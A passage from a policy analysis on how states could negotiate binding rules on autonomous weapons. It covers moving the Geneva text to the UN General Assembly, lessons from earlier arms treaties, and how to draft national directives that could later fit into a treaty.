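The Arms Trade Treaty shows how states can move a text out of a blocked forum. A UN conference negotiated it under a consensus rule, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block its adoption in March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The United States had won concessions during the negotiations and voted in favour, but it never ratified the treaty. China abstained, then joined in 2020.

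States could do the same with the Geneva elements. The Assembly could also deal with human rights law and police use, which fit badly in the CCW. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a commentary on the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, called for a resolution in October 2024 to start treaty negotiations in the Assembly. States chose informal talks instead, mostly because they didn't want to prejudge the Geneva group's work. Russia had objected even to the first resolution, in 2023, arguing that it sought to undermine what states had built in the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

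Negotiating quickly has drawbacks in the General Assembly too. The Assembly opened negotiations on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted it less than seven months later. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees thought states had drafted it in haste.

#### A separate treaty

A group of willing states could write the strongest rules, because no member would be trying to prevent them. Most of the people Blanchard and Goussac interviewed before the November conference considered this unlikely or undesirable until states had exhausted the options inside the UN. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen after the conference that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW. He thinks their choice will depend on whether the next two years of work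 produce meaningful results.

#### What a treaty achieves without the major powers

A treaty can influence countries that reject it. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had never joined the treaty banning them. That influence has limits, since the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from its old stocks in 2023.

Binding rules are also harder to abandon than guidance. In 2008 the US defence department decided that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the deadline in 2017 with a new memorandum. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, but they had to announce their withdrawal and wait six months. A party that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over.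 Ukraine announced a suspension instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

These withdrawals are still a warning that a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might lose members just when its limits began to matter. Such a treaty would probably attract more US allies if it had a clause like the one in the cluster munitions treaty, which lets members take part in joint operations with non-members.

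Treaty supporters would probably do best to stay in the CCW until November 2028 and announce now that they will take the text to the General Assembly if no binding protocol is ready by then. The major powers would have two years to influence the text and a reason to negotiate seriously. They could also use the time to weaken it, but supporters would not have to accept the weakened version at the General Assembly. Supporters could restore "predictability", "reliability" and the references to design and development there, because a single objection could no longer keep them out.

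### Connecting the two tracks

Guidance written in the meantime can make any of these routes easier if its authors plan for it.

Definitions are the simplest place to start. A ministry can use the Geneva group's September 2026 definition of an autonomous weapon in its own directive, even if it would have preferred different words. If every ministry invents its own definition, negotiators won't be able to tell whether two armies' experience concerns the same kind of weapon. Blanchard and Goussac recommend that states build on the elements text whatever form of instrument they want and wherever they want to negotiate it. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) had already proposed, on behalf of 42 parties, building on the text within the CCW and settling remaining issues during the negotiations.

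Drafters can also write clauses that would fit into a treaty, such as "Before each use, the commander shall set a time after which the weapon can no longer attack." Treaty negotiators would only have to add "Each party shall ensure that" at the beginning. A limit that is useful only to one army in one war, such as "Flights over the northern sector shall last no more than forty minutes," can go in a classified annex.

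By then, the army would also know whether the clause worked. It could report how often commanders asked for more time, and whether they had good reasons, without revealing the limit. An opponent who called time limits unworkable would have to answer that evidence. Blanchard and Goussac suggest regular national reports, modelled on those under the landmine treaty or the UN's voluntary programme against illicit small arms. That programme began in 2001 and didn't prevent states from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty 12 years later.

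#### Protecting existing law

Most guidance should state how it relates to the law. "This document does not replace or limit any legal obligation" stops a commander from treating the guidance as the whole of the law. "This document creates no legal obligations" is also true of most guidance, and it reassures governments that are reluctant to sign. But a sentence such as "These measures are not legally required" can do harm.

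States can create law without a treaty. A customary rule develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. If every army set time limits for its autonomous weapons but declared each time that it was acting only as a matter of policy, the practice would be weak evidence of a customary rule. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC, which think the law already requires human judgement and control, should be especially careful not to endorse such a declaration.

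#### Dates and promises

A directive needs a review date so that it doesn't become permanent by neglect. Early 2029 would suit, because the CCW's parties should have decided by then what to do with the Geneva group's text. An automatic expiry date would put more pressure on governments to agree on a treaty. But it could leave soldiers with no rule if the talks failed, so a compulsory review is safer.

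An invented closing section for a directive could combine these points:

> (1) "Autonomous weapon system" has the meaning given in the Geneva expert group's 2026 report. (2) This directive also applies to software that proposes, ranks or selects people or objects for attack. (3) This directive does not replace or limit any obligation under international law. (4) The ministry shall review this directive by March 2029, and within six months of the adoption of any treaty on autonomous weapons. (5) Until that review is complete, forces shall follow the stricter rule where this directive and the treaty differ.

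Paragraph 5 would apply even if the government had not yet joined the treaty. Some ministries will find that too demanding and could instead promise only to explain any difference.

A political declaration can go further by including a promise to negotiate a treaty, as the Oslo declaration did. States that oppose a treaty would then refuse to sign, and the declaration would lose any influence over their armed forces. One solution is to put the promise in an optional paragraph. Every signatory would accept the measures on training, time limits and records, and those that wanted a treaty would also promise to start negotiations by a certain date. Researchers could then see whether states that had accepted only the practical measures later accepted the optional paragraph too. If many did, the declaration would look more like a step towards a treaty. If they cited the measures as a reason not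 to, the critics would have a much stronger case.

#### Decision-support software

The UN's separate discussion of military AI explicitly excludes autonomous weapons, and the Geneva talks exclude software that only advises. The UN discussion has broad support. In November 2025 the First Committee approved the resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. Blanchard and Goussac found that governments mostly want to avoid duplicating or contradicting work in other forums, and give little thought to how the discussions could help each other. Some treaty supporters also resist merging the discussions because doing so might look like admitting that the CCW had failed.

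Guidance can connect the subjects without merging them. A treaty might cover the truck-ranking program only when it sends its rankings straight to a munition. A directive can require the same tests, records and named commander when the program advises an analyst, so the army doesn't have to work out which rules apply each time someone changes a setting.

Governments could use the same headings in their UN reports on targeting software as in those on autonomous weapons. If the General Assembly later created a standing panel of experts, as some of Blanchard and Goussac's interviewees suggested for autonomous weapons, the panel could read both sets of reports. The UN's existing scientific panel on AI can't do this because its mandate covers only non-military uses.
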